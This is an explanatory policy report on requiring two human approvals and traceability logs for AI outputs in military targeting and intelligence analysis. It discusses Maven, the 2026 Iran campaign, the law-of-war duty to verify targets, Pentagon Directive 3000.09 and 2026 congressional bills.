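# Dual authorisation and traceability logging for AI outputs in targeting and intelligence analysis

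## How AI outputs enter targeting and intelligence analysis

Armed forces and intelligence services collect far more imagery, intercepted communications and reporting than their staff can review, and they increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort it. The software marks vehicles in satellite pictures, joins records from different sensors, ranks possible targets and drafts text. A commander may then order a strike based on the output, or an analyst may publish an assessment that other agencies cite. Two controls apply between the output and the action. Dual authorisation requires a second person's approval before anyone acts, and traceability logging keeps a record from which investigators can later reconstruct the decision. Both have to fit into military and intelligence procedures that are much older than the AI.

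### How a target becomes a strike

Targeting is the process by which a military chooses what to attack and how. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) quotes the Pentagon's manual, which defines a target as "an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary", so belonging to the enemy is not enough by itself. For example, when the adversary is a terrorist network, a front company that ships weapons for it is a possible target.

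The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* (2021) describes the six-phase cycle that the US services share. The *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) has since announced a revision of the publication. In the first phase, the joint force commander, who leads all the services' forces in an operation, sets the objectives. Analysts and specialists called targeteers then study an enemy system, such as an air defence network, to find the parts it depends on. The air, land, sea and other commands submit target nominations, which are proposals to consider a particular person or object for attack, with supporting evidence.

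Each nomination then goes through two checks. In vetting, the national intelligence agencies verify the intelligence and analysis behind it. In target validation, staff ask whether the target still matters to the objective and whether attacking it would comply with the law of war, and they repeat these questions until forces have struck the target or dropped it. Hospitals, schools and other protected places go on a no-strike list. The remaining nominations go into a single ranked list.

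Weapons specialists work out which munition would have the desired effect and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. Judge advocates, the military's lawyers, review targets against the law of war and the operation's rules of engagement. They advise the commander, who decides whether to approve the ranked list in whole or in part. Staff turn the approved list into orders, crews plan and fly the missions, and assessment teams report whether each strike had the intended effect. Many people therefore handle a planned target before anyone attacks it, but most check only one aspect of it, and the commander's approval covers a list rather than a single target.

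Planned targeting, which the Air Force calls deliberate targeting, takes days. Staff usually spend 72 to 96 hours preparing the air tasking order, a schedule of missions that normally covers 24 hours. Dynamic targeting handles targets identified too late for the order, in six quicker steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Its most urgent cases include time-sensitive targets, which the joint force commander has validated as needing an immediate response. The categories overlap. A bridge that must be destroyed at a particular hour is time-sensitive even if planners chose it weeks earlier, and a planned order can include a moving target.

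The main consideration in designing an approval step is how long reviewers have. Dynamic targeting involves essentially the same checks, but staff may have only minutes to complete them, and the Air Force advises commanders to let staff work on several steps at once. Staff in the operations centre validate the target, check the legal restrictions and obtain approval within the single "target" step. The air commander may delegate the authority to engage to the centre's director or its chief of combat operations. When an armed drone finds its own target, the last steps may proceed without lengthy coordination or approval. A second signature adds little delay to a four-day cycle, but in dynamic targeting the time it takes could mean losing the chance to strike.

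### How an intelligence report travels

The Air Force divides intelligence work into five steps, in order: planning and direction, collection, processing and exploitation, analysis and production, and dissemination and integration. Suppose a commander asks whether a compound is still a military base. Collection managers task a satellite or an intercept station. Specialists make the raw material usable by translating the speech or labelling the picture. An analyst weighs it against earlier reporting and drafts an assessment, which a more senior colleague usually reviews. This review happens at some point during "production" and is not a separate step in the Air Force's list. Someone then decides who may receive the report, and sharing it with an allied government requires a separate disclosure decision.

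After the report is released, other analysts cite it, and database teams copy its findings into the records that targeteers use to build target folders. A reader of those records may not know how old the underlying observation is. This appears to be how out-of-date agency data led US forces to a school in Minab, Iran, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026).

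### Where the software comes in

Most military AI used in targeting and intelligence analysis is a decision-support system, which analyses, ranks or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) sort the outputs into descriptions of what is there, forecasts and recommendations.

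Military decision support systems are decades old. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that computes an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. It follows fixed rules and always returns the same answer for the same inputs, so a reviewer can repeat the calculation. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from large datasets, and even specialists often struggle to trace how an input led to an output. Nadibaidze and colleagues also distrust the word "support", because it implies that the software strengthens human judgement, which it seems to weaken in some uses.

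Object detection comes earliest in the chain. A computer-vision model scans satellite or drone imagery and draws a box around anything resembling a target such as a missile launcher. The argument for using it is that there is too much imagery for analysts to review themselves. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the firm's imagery. With that much imagery, analysts can check what the model boxed but can hardly check everything else.

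Data fusion software then combines imagery, radar, intercepts and documents on one map. Ranking tools order the results, for example by listing the aircraft that could reach a target soonest. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, use this information to answer questions in plain English, summarise documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections and propose courses of action. One language model tool also helps staff at the end of the intelligence process, when they handle requests to release intelligence to allies.

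AI outputs become inputs to later stages of analysis. A bounding box in an image becomes a database entry, and the entry becomes a clause in a summary. The officer who reads the summary sees a confident sentence without the image detection behind it.

Software used in this way is not an autonomous weapon, which Blanchard and Bruun define as a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and apply force to targets without human intervention. Such a weapon need not contain AI, and some classifications include landmines. An autonomous weapon acts only in the execution phase, while decision support can shape the choice of targets long before then. A false identification by an autonomous weapon can kill directly, while one by a decision-support system such as Israel's Lavender does harm only if a person acts on it. That person is the only safeguard, and the distinction between the two kinds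 of system means little in practice if, as Blanchard and Bruun warn can happen, the person's role shrinks to passively approving whatever the system recommends.

### Maven Smart System and the Iran campaign

The best-documented system of this kind is the US military's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, founded by the Pentagon in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, became the main industry partner. According to CSIS, the installation at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. In one program, a user can select a detection, compare the aircraft or other weapons within reach, order the strike and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the same work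 used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

The system also includes the approval step. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes how the Army's version sends a strike request up the chain of command for a decision. The same program therefore produces the output and delivers it to the person who must judge it, which makes logging easier but independent review more difficult.

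Maven's language-model layer has run on Anthropic's Claude, which Palantir connects to the system through its own software. Accounts of Claude's role conflict. During the US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the Washington Post reported that Maven and Claude together had produced target suggestions with coordinates and priorities. The Decoder's summary of that report says "the system" suggested hundreds of targets, while The Jerusalem Post's version says Claude did. Lyngaas's CNN report, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, cites multiple sources who said that tools like Claude flagged potential targets. Defense One, relying on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, reports instead that Claude makes no targeting recommendations itself and serves as an interface that coordinates other models, several of which predate it.

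These accounts may be compatible. If detection models find the objects and a language model gathers them into a ranked answer, a user would reasonably say that Claude suggested the targets, and an engineer would reasonably deny it. No one could settle which model was responsible from a log that stored only the final answer. The Decoder also relays a Guardian report that Palantir's system recommends weapons and uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike, which would mean that software is involved in legal review too. Palantir describes its software as able to run on various models, so the model can change while the interface stays the same. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a contract dispute, and President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

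Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, wrote in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, while AI could reduce work that took hours or days to seconds. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) opens with that statement.

### What the speed figures rest on

Accounts of Maven often repeat the claim that 20 people now do targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003. The claim comes from Probasco's 2024 study of the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, but the study's own finding is more modest. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, without attributing quotations, and watched one exercise. The study found that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, had shown it could match the performance of the celebrated cell of the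 2003 Iraq war, which "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". Scarlet Dragon ends with live rounds fired at practice targets. By 2026, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco were making the stronger claim that 20 people had accomplished targeting work that had "required" 2,000. The comparison covers staffing and efficiency but not how often either cell chose the wrong target.

Probasco also reports that the Army next aims to make 1,000 good decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. If a cell of 20 people did nothing else and each decision took one person, they would have 72 seconds per decision. Requiring two people to look at each case would cut that to 36 seconds.

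The other number, about 1,000 targets in the first day of the Iran campaign, goes back at least to General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. At a briefing on 2 March 2026, Caine spoke of "striking more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours", according to the Department of War's transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. In his prepared remarks, he credited months and in some cases years of deliberate planning, and did not mention AI. The Washington Post linked the number to AI within days, in a report relayed by The News in *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026).

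Erik Kurilla, the retired general who ran CENTCOM before Cooper, provides better support for the connection. Lyngaas quotes him as saying that the command had built a system to strike "over a thousand targets every 24 hours", and that Cooper was using it against Iran. However, the first day was prepared over months, so it is much weaker evidence of how fast anyone could find and validate new targets than of how fast forces could strike.

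The opening rate did not last either. CENTCOM counted more than 1,250 targets struck after 48 hours (WDEF, *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*) and more than 13,000 by 6 April (CENTCOM, *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet*, 2026). That averages about 350 a day, still a heavy load for anyone who has to review each one. Claims about how much AI has sped up targeting are less reliable. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven. In Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, an anonymous official credits language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

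### The two controls on one chain

An invented case shows where each control acts.

1. A detection model marks three objects in a warehouse yard as missile launchers.
2. An analyst looks at the marks, asks a language model to summarise earlier reporting on the site, and submits a target nomination.
3. Validation staff check the nomination, and a military lawyer gives advice.
4. An officer with authority over the strike approves or rejects it.
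5. An aircraft hits the yard, and an assessment team writes up the result.

The analyst is the originator, who runs the AI system and puts its output forward for use. The officer is the authoriser, who has the authority to approve or reject acting on it. Dual authorisation requires two qualified people to each approve an action before it goes ahead. The originator's signature at step 2 is the first approval, and the authoriser's at step 4 is the second. The lawyer's advice informs the second approval but does not count as one. A related rule, separation of duties, prevents the same person from both originating and authorising an action. Without it, a hurried officer could run the query and sign for the strike alone.

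The traceability log covers all five steps, linking the records of who asked an AI system what, what it returned, who approved it and what followed. Investigators can work back from the strike to trace the output's lineage, the chain connecting it to the data, model and earlier products behind it. They can also work forward from the detection to find the downstream actions, meaning everything anyone did because of it. If the launchers turn out to have been lorries loaded with pipe, step 4 was the only point at which dual authorisation could have caught the error. The log could not have prevented the strike, but investigators can use it to find out whether the error began with the model, the summary or the people, and which other nominations rest on the same detection.

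For an intelligence report, the chain is the same up to step 4, where the authoriser approves release instead of a strike. After release, the log must also cover every later product that cites the report.

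## Why and when an AI output needs two separate approvals

Organisations required two people for dangerous or valuable tasks long before they used AI. The nuclear two-person rule guards against unauthorised and malicious acts, while separation of duties in finance and computer security guards against fraud and error. AI adds a danger that these rules only partly address: honest people may accept a wrong output because it looks convincing.

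### Two precedents

The US military does not let anyone work alone on a nuclear weapon. Under the US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), units mark out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present for any task. Both must have passed a reliability screening, know the task's safety requirements and be able to spot a wrong step promptly. Two people with only interim certification cannot form a team. Leaving someone alone with an opportunity to tamper counts as a violation even if that person touches nothing.

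This rule covers the handling of weapons and the execution of orders, but not the decision to use the weapons. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) restates that this decision belongs to the President alone. The two officers in a Minuteman missile launch centre must agree that an order is authentic and then turn their keys together, but it is not their job to judge whether the target is right. The nuclear rule is therefore a good model for stopping a rogue operator, but not for improving a judgement about a target.

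Segregation of duties comes closer. In an accounts office, one clerk enters an invoice and someone else approves the payment, so neither can pay a fictitious supplier alone. The approver can also catch an honest mistake by comparing the invoice with the order and the delivery note. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), a handbook for federal managers from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, includes segregation of duties among the controls managers should design. Fraud and improper payments are among the main risks it addresses.

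NIST, the US standards agency, includes both separation of duties and dual authorisation in its catalogue of computer security controls. The entry on separation of duties, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, addresses people who abuse privileges they legitimately hold. The entry on dual authorisation, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, requires two authorised people to approve a sensitive command before it runs, and suggests rotating the duty so that pairs have less chance to collude.

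The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* justifies dividing a task between two people on the grounds that they are much less likely to conspire than one person is to misbehave alone. This argument is sound for dishonesty but much weaker for honest error, because two people who read the same mistaken summary can both believe it. The accounts office avoids this problem only because the approver can check a delivery note.

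### What AI changes

AI speeds up the nomination of targets, but checking them does not speed up to match. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), relays estimates that military decision-support systems could cut the time needed to find and analyse a target from hours to minutes, or from minutes to seconds. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) points out that if reviewers spend more time on each target, the same staff get through fewer targets. Review becomes the bottleneck, and commanders come under pressure to shorten it.

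Israel's reported use of its Lavender system in Gaza is the usual example, though the facts are disputed. In the account by +972 Magazine that Wolf summarises, Lavender scored most residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and proposed those above a threshold as targets. Operators reportedly checked only that the target was male. A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, notes that the account drew on six unnamed intelligence officers and that operators reportedly took about 20 seconds per target. The Israeli military called the figures baseless and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

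Wolf uses the case as an illustration without assuming that the report is accurate, and the underlying problem exists whether or not it is. Lowering the threshold on any scoring system finds more of the real targets but also marks more civilians as targets. Lowering it takes no effort, but it creates more people to review without adding reviewers.

The originator may also be unable to explain the output. An analyst who built a case by hand can say what evidence supports it, but a scoring system may infer that someone belongs to an armed group from indirect signs, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or moving house often. None of these signs makes a person a lawful target, and each is weak evidence by itself. In Wolf's invented example, someone who shows all ten signs in a set has a 90% chance of being a member, and someone who shows nine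 might have an 80% or 75% chance, depending on which is missing.

Wolf doubts that an operator could retrace such a classification in the time that military operations allow. The operator can still ask whether the result looks right, or check a fact that the system did not use. The second check is more useful if the fact is well chosen, because it adds information. Checking only that a target is male adds very little.

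A third change is that one person can now do what used to take several. The ICRC warns that a single system may merge many analytical steps that each once involved a person, leaving the user only to approve or reject the result. Suppose an officer asks a language model for signs that a compound is a military base, keeps the most persuasive answer and signs the nomination. The same officer has chosen the question, selected the answer and judged it. Evidence that the compound has since become a clinic might appear only in reply to a different question, which someone who did not write the prompt is more likely to ask.

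Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong and the originator catches half of the errors, leaving 50. An authoriser who also catches half would reduce them to 25, provided the two people miss errors for unrelated reasons. But if the authoriser sees only the summary that persuaded the originator, the remaining errors are the ones that look most convincing, and nearly all 50 may get through. A second signature therefore adds very little unless the authoriser has separate evidence. Every extra check also takes time and leads to the rejection of some real targets.

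### What the law of war requires

The law of war requires adequate verification, which one person can sometimes provide, and has no general rule that a second person must approve an attack.

The main provision is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to "do everything feasible to ..." that the targets are military objectives and not civilians or civilian objects. Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the duty is also customary law, so it binds states that have not joined the Protocol, such as the United States.

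The article does not list the steps that verification involves. Sari derives four from its wording and history:

1. Gather information about the possible target.
2. Assess how reliable that information is.
3. Decide whether the target is legally a military objective.
4. Confirm that the person or object about to be attacked is the one that the first three steps concerned.

The last step matters a great deal for AI detections. Rocket launchers are military objectives as a class, but that does not establish whether the object in a particular image is a launcher or a lorry. The duty also continues until the attack begins. Danish and Norwegian military manuals state that putting a target on an approved list does not fulfil this duty.

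The drafters deliberately left the steps open. The ICRC explained at the time that each state should work out the details to suit how its own forces are organised. The drafters also rejected wording that would have obliged attackers to "ensure" that a target was military, because no one could always do so. The duty therefore concerns the attacker's effort rather than the result. The British manual applies it to everyone from commanders-in-chief to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. If a lone soldier can meet the duty, it cannot always require two people.

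The law could still require a second check in some circumstances. "Feasible" means practicable, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf interprets this to mean that a precaution is feasible when the civilian harm it prevents outweighs the military disadvantage it causes, including delay. Suppose a qualified reviewer is available, would probably catch errors and needs ten minutes, and the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow. On Wolf's test, a commander would struggle to justify skipping the review. This is an inference from the test, not a settled rule about second approvals.

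Two approvals are not enough by themselves. The ICRC considers it unlikely that anyone could meet the legal duty by relying on the output of a single decision-support system. Denmark's manual calls for several types of intelligence, preferably independent of one another. These sources are much more definite about independent evidence than about independent people, so a rule that only adds a second approver does not address the main legal concern.

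The duties of precaution also require attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, choose weapons and methods that minimise harm to them, and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Sari explains that attackers must verify the target before making that comparison, because the comparison applies only to attacks on military objectives. If the supposed launcher is a lorry full of pipe, a careful estimate of the harm to nearby houses does not make the strike lawful.

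The ICRC holds that people cannot transfer responsibility for these judgements to a machine, and Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, add that this responsibility persists whatever the technology or its degree of autonomy. An officer who approves a strike answers for that decision. Under Articles 86 and 87 of the Protocol, which set out command responsibility, superiors also answer for their subordinates' breaches if they knew of the breaches, or had information that should have alerted them, and failed to take feasible steps to stop them. Neither article mentions a second approval, but both give commanders a reason to want one. A commander who knows that operators are approving AI nominations within seconds and lets them continue could hardly claim ignorance later.

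### The case against a second approval

Deliberate targeting generally has plenty of reviewers already. It involves vetting, validation, legal advice and the commander's approval, and NATO's procedure, as Sari describes it, also requires a final identification just before the attack. Another signature would probably add little. It makes more sense to count the commander's approval as the second approval, provided that someone in the chain has compared the AI output with its underlying sources.

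That condition can fail even when the chain is long. Validation staff work on the target folder, which describes the target, and may do so days or weeks before the strike. If a detection model put the error into the folder, each later reviewer may be checking the same mistaken description. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue from the reported Israeli cases that such systems increasingly help identify, select and nominate targets, the work that fills the folder. Dynamic targeting offers even less protection because validation and approval share one step, and Sari notes that a single cell often handles both. Requiring a second person would make the most difference in dynamic targeting.

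A more serious objection is that delay can cause deaths. If a rocket crew is about to fire on a town, the minute spent finding another officer may lead to more deaths than a mistaken strike would. The Cove describes a commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by a coalition partner's model, with 30 of those seconds given to the legal officer. The older rules also account for urgency. NIST tells organisations to consider the risks of dual authorisation where public safety depends on an immediate response. The US Air Force permits departures from its two-person rule when an emergency immediately threatens people or the security of a weapon, but does not count war-plan exercises as emergencies.

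But haste also kills people, and the ICRC points out that militaries themselves recognise "tactical patience", or deliberately slowing down, as a way to reduce civilian casualties. Urgency also has different causes. Troops under fire may die while they wait for an approval. When a target is about to drive away, waiting loses a chance to strike, but there may be another. An exception for emergencies should cover the troops under fire, but if it covers every target that might move, it will apply to most dynamic targeting.

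The Cove proposes a compromise called the "second pair of eyes rule". A second authority would review AI-recommended strikes only above a set threshold, such as a high estimate of civilian harm or a recommendation from a partner's system, and the unit's procedures would cap the delay. However, the article offers no evidence on how long a useful review takes, and if the cap were shorter than that, the second authority would sign off without properly checking the recommendation.

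The last objection is that two approvals blur responsibility. Each person may assume that the other did the checking, and after a wrongful strike each can blame the other. But a second signature does not reduce either person's legal duty. Sari applies that duty to anyone with discretion over how an attack proceeds, and treats the commander's final approval as the point where command takes responsibility for the verification behind it. The state also remains liable. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, accepts that some military AI complicates individual responsibility but argues that it raises no unique problem for state responsibility.

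Prosecuting individuals is harder, because prosecutors generally have to prove what a person knew or intended, and each signatory could claim to have relied on the other in good faith. This is a serious problem if both people sign the same statement. It is much less serious if the originator signs for what the sources show, and the authoriser signs for having checked them and for the decision to act. An investigator could then tell which statement was false.

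### A rule for sorting outputs

Requiring two approvals for every output would bury the reviewers, and the important cases would get less attention as a result. The Cove suggests that Australia's defence department publish a matrix that sorts uses by targeting phase, by tempo and by whether the AI supports, recommends or also executes a decision. It leaves the contents of the matrix to the department. A simpler rule, which also works for intelligence products, needs three questions:

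1. **Consequence.** If the output is wrong and someone acts on it, could a person die, suffer injury or lose their liberty, or could other agencies base serious decisions on the error? If not, one approval is enough.
2. **Reversibility.** Could someone find and undo the mistake before it does that harm? If so, one approval and occasional spot checks will do. If not, two people must approve before anyone acts.
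3. **Time.** Can a second person examine the evidence before the action has to happen? If so, the action waits. If not, one person may approve it only when waiting would put people in greater danger than acting, and a second person reviews the decision as soon as possible afterwards.

The third question is stricter than the law, which lets commanders weigh the loss of a military opportunity. A force could choose a looser exception, but it should write the exception down before the operation, when no one is under pressure to act before a target escapes.

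The action that follows determines the category, whatever kind of output it is. The table shows the usual result for five common cases.

| Output | Likely harm if wrong | Can anyone undo it? | Usual time available | Approvals before action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation for an analyst's use | Wasted work | Yes, the recording remains | Hours | One |
| Imagery cue that prompts a closer look | A wasted flight or search | Yes | Minutes to hours | One |
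| Published assessment | Other agencies repeat the error | Only in part | Hours to days | Two |
| Detention recommendation | An innocent person loses their liberty | Only in part | Minutes to days | Two |
| Strike nomination | Civilians die | No | Minutes to days | Two |

A machine translation normally needs approval only from the analyst who uses it, because anyone can return to the recording. It needs a second approval if a single phrase becomes the main evidence for a strike or an arrest. "The package is ready" might refer to a bomb or a parcel, so a second linguist should listen to the original without first reading the machine's version.

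Imagery cues, such as the boxes a detection model draws, are far too numerous for double approval, and a second approver would not find objects the model missed. A cue moves up a category when someone proposes to enter it as a confirmed military object in a database that targeteers use.

A published assessment is hard to take back once other reports have cited it. Most assessments leave time for a second approval. The senior colleague who already reviews the draft can give it if they open some of the sources rather than only editing the prose. An urgent warning of an attack can go out on one approval if it is labelled as not reviewed by a second person.

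Article 57 covers attacks, not detention, but the ICRC lists decisions on whom to detain, and for how long, among the possible uses of AI systems. Releasing someone who was wrongly detained does not give back the time or undo what happened in custody. The Fourth Geneva Convention gives interned civilians a right to have the decision reconsidered or to appeal, but only once they are already interned. Two people should therefore approve a planned detention in advance. Soldiers at a checkpoint may have to hold someone on one person's decision. The second approval should then follow within hours, and the detainee should go free if it does not.

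A strike nomination needs two approvals unless the narrow emergency exception applies. Because verification continues until the attack, the approvals should lapse if the facts behind them change. For example, if a drone loses sight of a target vehicle under a bridge and a similar one comes out the other side, the crew needs to identify the second vehicle before anyone fires, even though two officers have already approved the strike.

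## What current rules and proposed laws require

The main AI rules for Western armed forces call for human judgement over the use of force, and some call for records, but none requires a second person to approve each AI output. The European Union's AI Act requires two people to confirm certain AI identifications, but it exempts military use.

How firmly a text binds depends on who can change it. A statute binds a defence ministry until the legislature amends it, but the ministry can rewrite its own directives, which bind its staff. Principles and joint declarations are political commitments, and a bill binds nobody until it passes. The law of war's duty to verify targets applies regardless of a country's AI policy.

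### The Pentagon's own rules

The central US text is Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), an internal policy that binds the armed services, the combatant commands and the defence agencies. These bodies must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. The directive allows some weapons to select and engage targets by themselves after activation, so the phrase does not mean that a person must approve every attack.

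Two US under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before fielding. These officials approve a design, perhaps years before anyone uses it, and never see the targets, so their approval is no substitute for two people approving a strike. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected, are exempt from this senior review. So are some defensive systems, such as supervised weapons that intercept attacks on a base or ship.

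The clause on records requires the technology and data behind a weapon to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", to a degree that fits the possible consequences of a mistaken attack. Under this clause, an auditor could reasonably ask to see how a system works and what data it relies on. The clause does not require a record of what the system recommended on a particular day, who saw the recommendation or why they accepted it, and it sets no retention period.

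The directive's scope is the bigger problem, because it excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". In the hypothetical warehouse yard case, the directive could cover a guided missile fired at the yard, but probably not the detection model and the language model behind the nomination. Maven makes weapon systems harder to separate from other systems, because a user can go from a detection to a strike order in one program. Even the definitions for weapons are disputed, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating them instead of starting again.

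The department's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in February 2020, apply more broadly, covering its AI capabilities in general. One of them, "traceable", requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation, with auditable methods, data sources and design documents. Despite its name, this principle is closer to a requirement for good technical documentation than for a log. A unit could have complete documentation for its detection model but no record of which objects the model marked or whether an analyst accepted the marks.

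Joint doctrine could also include a review step, and Bloomberg reported a revision of the joint targeting doctrine in April 2026. US joint doctrine is authoritative, but commanders may depart from it in exceptional circumstances, so a check found only in doctrine is easier to skip than one in a statute. Written policy is also an unreliable guide to practice, as GAO found in October 2026 that adherence to the Pentagon's responsible-AI guidelines was uneven.

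On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to update the directive within 90 days, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. That put the deadline in early September, so anyone applying the 2023 text should check that it is still current. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, note that the president's memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with external regulators. The first people to examine a log would then usually belong to the organisation whose decisions it records.

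### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress introduced several bills on military AI in 2026, and three of them take different approaches. Section 1513 of the House defence bill, H.R. 8800, would order the Pentagon to write new policy. This report uses the section's wording from the May 2026 subcommittee version in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656), introduced on 2 June, would set conditions that high-risk AI must meet before deployment. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697), or HALO Act, introduced on 8 June, would set design rules for weapons that use AI.

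| | Section 1513 (H.R. 8800) | S. 4656 | HALO Act (S. 4697) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Weapons, plus AI that supports or influences decisions to use force | "High-consequence" AI, including target recommendation for lethal operations | Weapons that use AI to generate, rank, recommend or engage targets |
| Human decision | Left to the new policy | AI may not replace accountable human judgement on force or detention | A designated commander has ultimate control over the use of force |
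| Second person | Left to the new policy | Not for each output | In some cases, such as force against a previously unauthorised target |
| Log | "Appropriate" rules on traceability, which the Pentagon would write | Logging and retention sufficient for investigations | Records of target data, decision logic and operator actions |
| Senior approval before use | Left to the new policy | One official, in writing | Three officials, for most autonomous weapons |

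Section 1513 would close the gap in scope. It would cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force, explicitly including target development and weaponeering (matching weapons to targets). Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Clark reasons that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, who check one another as they work. Software can now choose the targets, the weapons and the plan of attack, and nobody can easily find out how it reached its answer.

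The section leaves most decisions to the Pentagon, which would have a year from enactment to sort systems into categories and set approval and oversight requirements for each. The categories would be based on factors such as mission, autonomy, human involvement and consequence. The Pentagon could require two approvals for every AI-assisted strike nomination, or for none. It would not have to suspend any activity in the meantime, but it would report on progress after 180 days and then twice a year until the end of 2032.

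One argument for leaving the details open is that a department can amend a policy faster than Congress can amend a statute. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in targeting needs legislative oversight, but that the hard part would be loosening restrictions promptly as the technology improves. However, the department could also weaken the policy quickly, and it is under presidential orders to remove barriers. The drafting also favours looser requirements. Approval requirements must be "operationally responsive" and override requirements "combat-effective", and no clause sets a minimum.

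A neighbouring provision, section 1512, would create a registry tracking the version history of AI systems on the Pentagon's shared platforms. If an audit found that one version of a detection model mistook lorries for launchers, the registry would help show when that version was in service. Investigators could then find the affected nominations, provided that the log of each output named the version.

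S. 4656 is more specific about which systems it covers. The Pentagon would have to treat AI used "in support of lethal targeting decisions" as high-consequence, and the bill expressly includes intelligence fusion. The yard's detection model and language model would both be covered. Before deployment, an official no lower than an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to confirm in writing that the application met eight requirements, including realistic testing, legal review, and logging and retention "sufficient to support oversight, investigation, and after-action review". Congress would normally receive 15 days' notice before the first deployment of each category.

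This bill also comes closest to giving the decision-maker a real chance to disagree with the system. Each deployed application would need an identified decision-maker, or chain of decision-makers, with training in how the system fails, the practical ability to stop it, and access to the information behind its significant outputs. They would also need procedures for referring doubtful outputs for "further human review". Because this second review would happen only if the first person had doubts, it would miss errors that the first person found convincing. Access to the underlying information would also be required only "to the extent technically feasible", which could excuse a supplier whose model's outputs cannot be explained.

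The HALO Act has the strongest logging requirement. A covered system must create and maintain records of target selection data, decision logic and human operator actions, including the accountable commander, "sufficiently detailed to enable post-engagement review of compliance". Investigators need all three kinds of record. If software identified an object as a launcher, the target data would show which image it used, and the decision logic would show why it made that identification. Only the record of operator actions would show whether anyone opened the image before approving. Decision logic is the hardest of the three to supply for a neural network, and the bill does not define it. A supplier might offer a confidence score, but that would explain very little about why the model chose that object.

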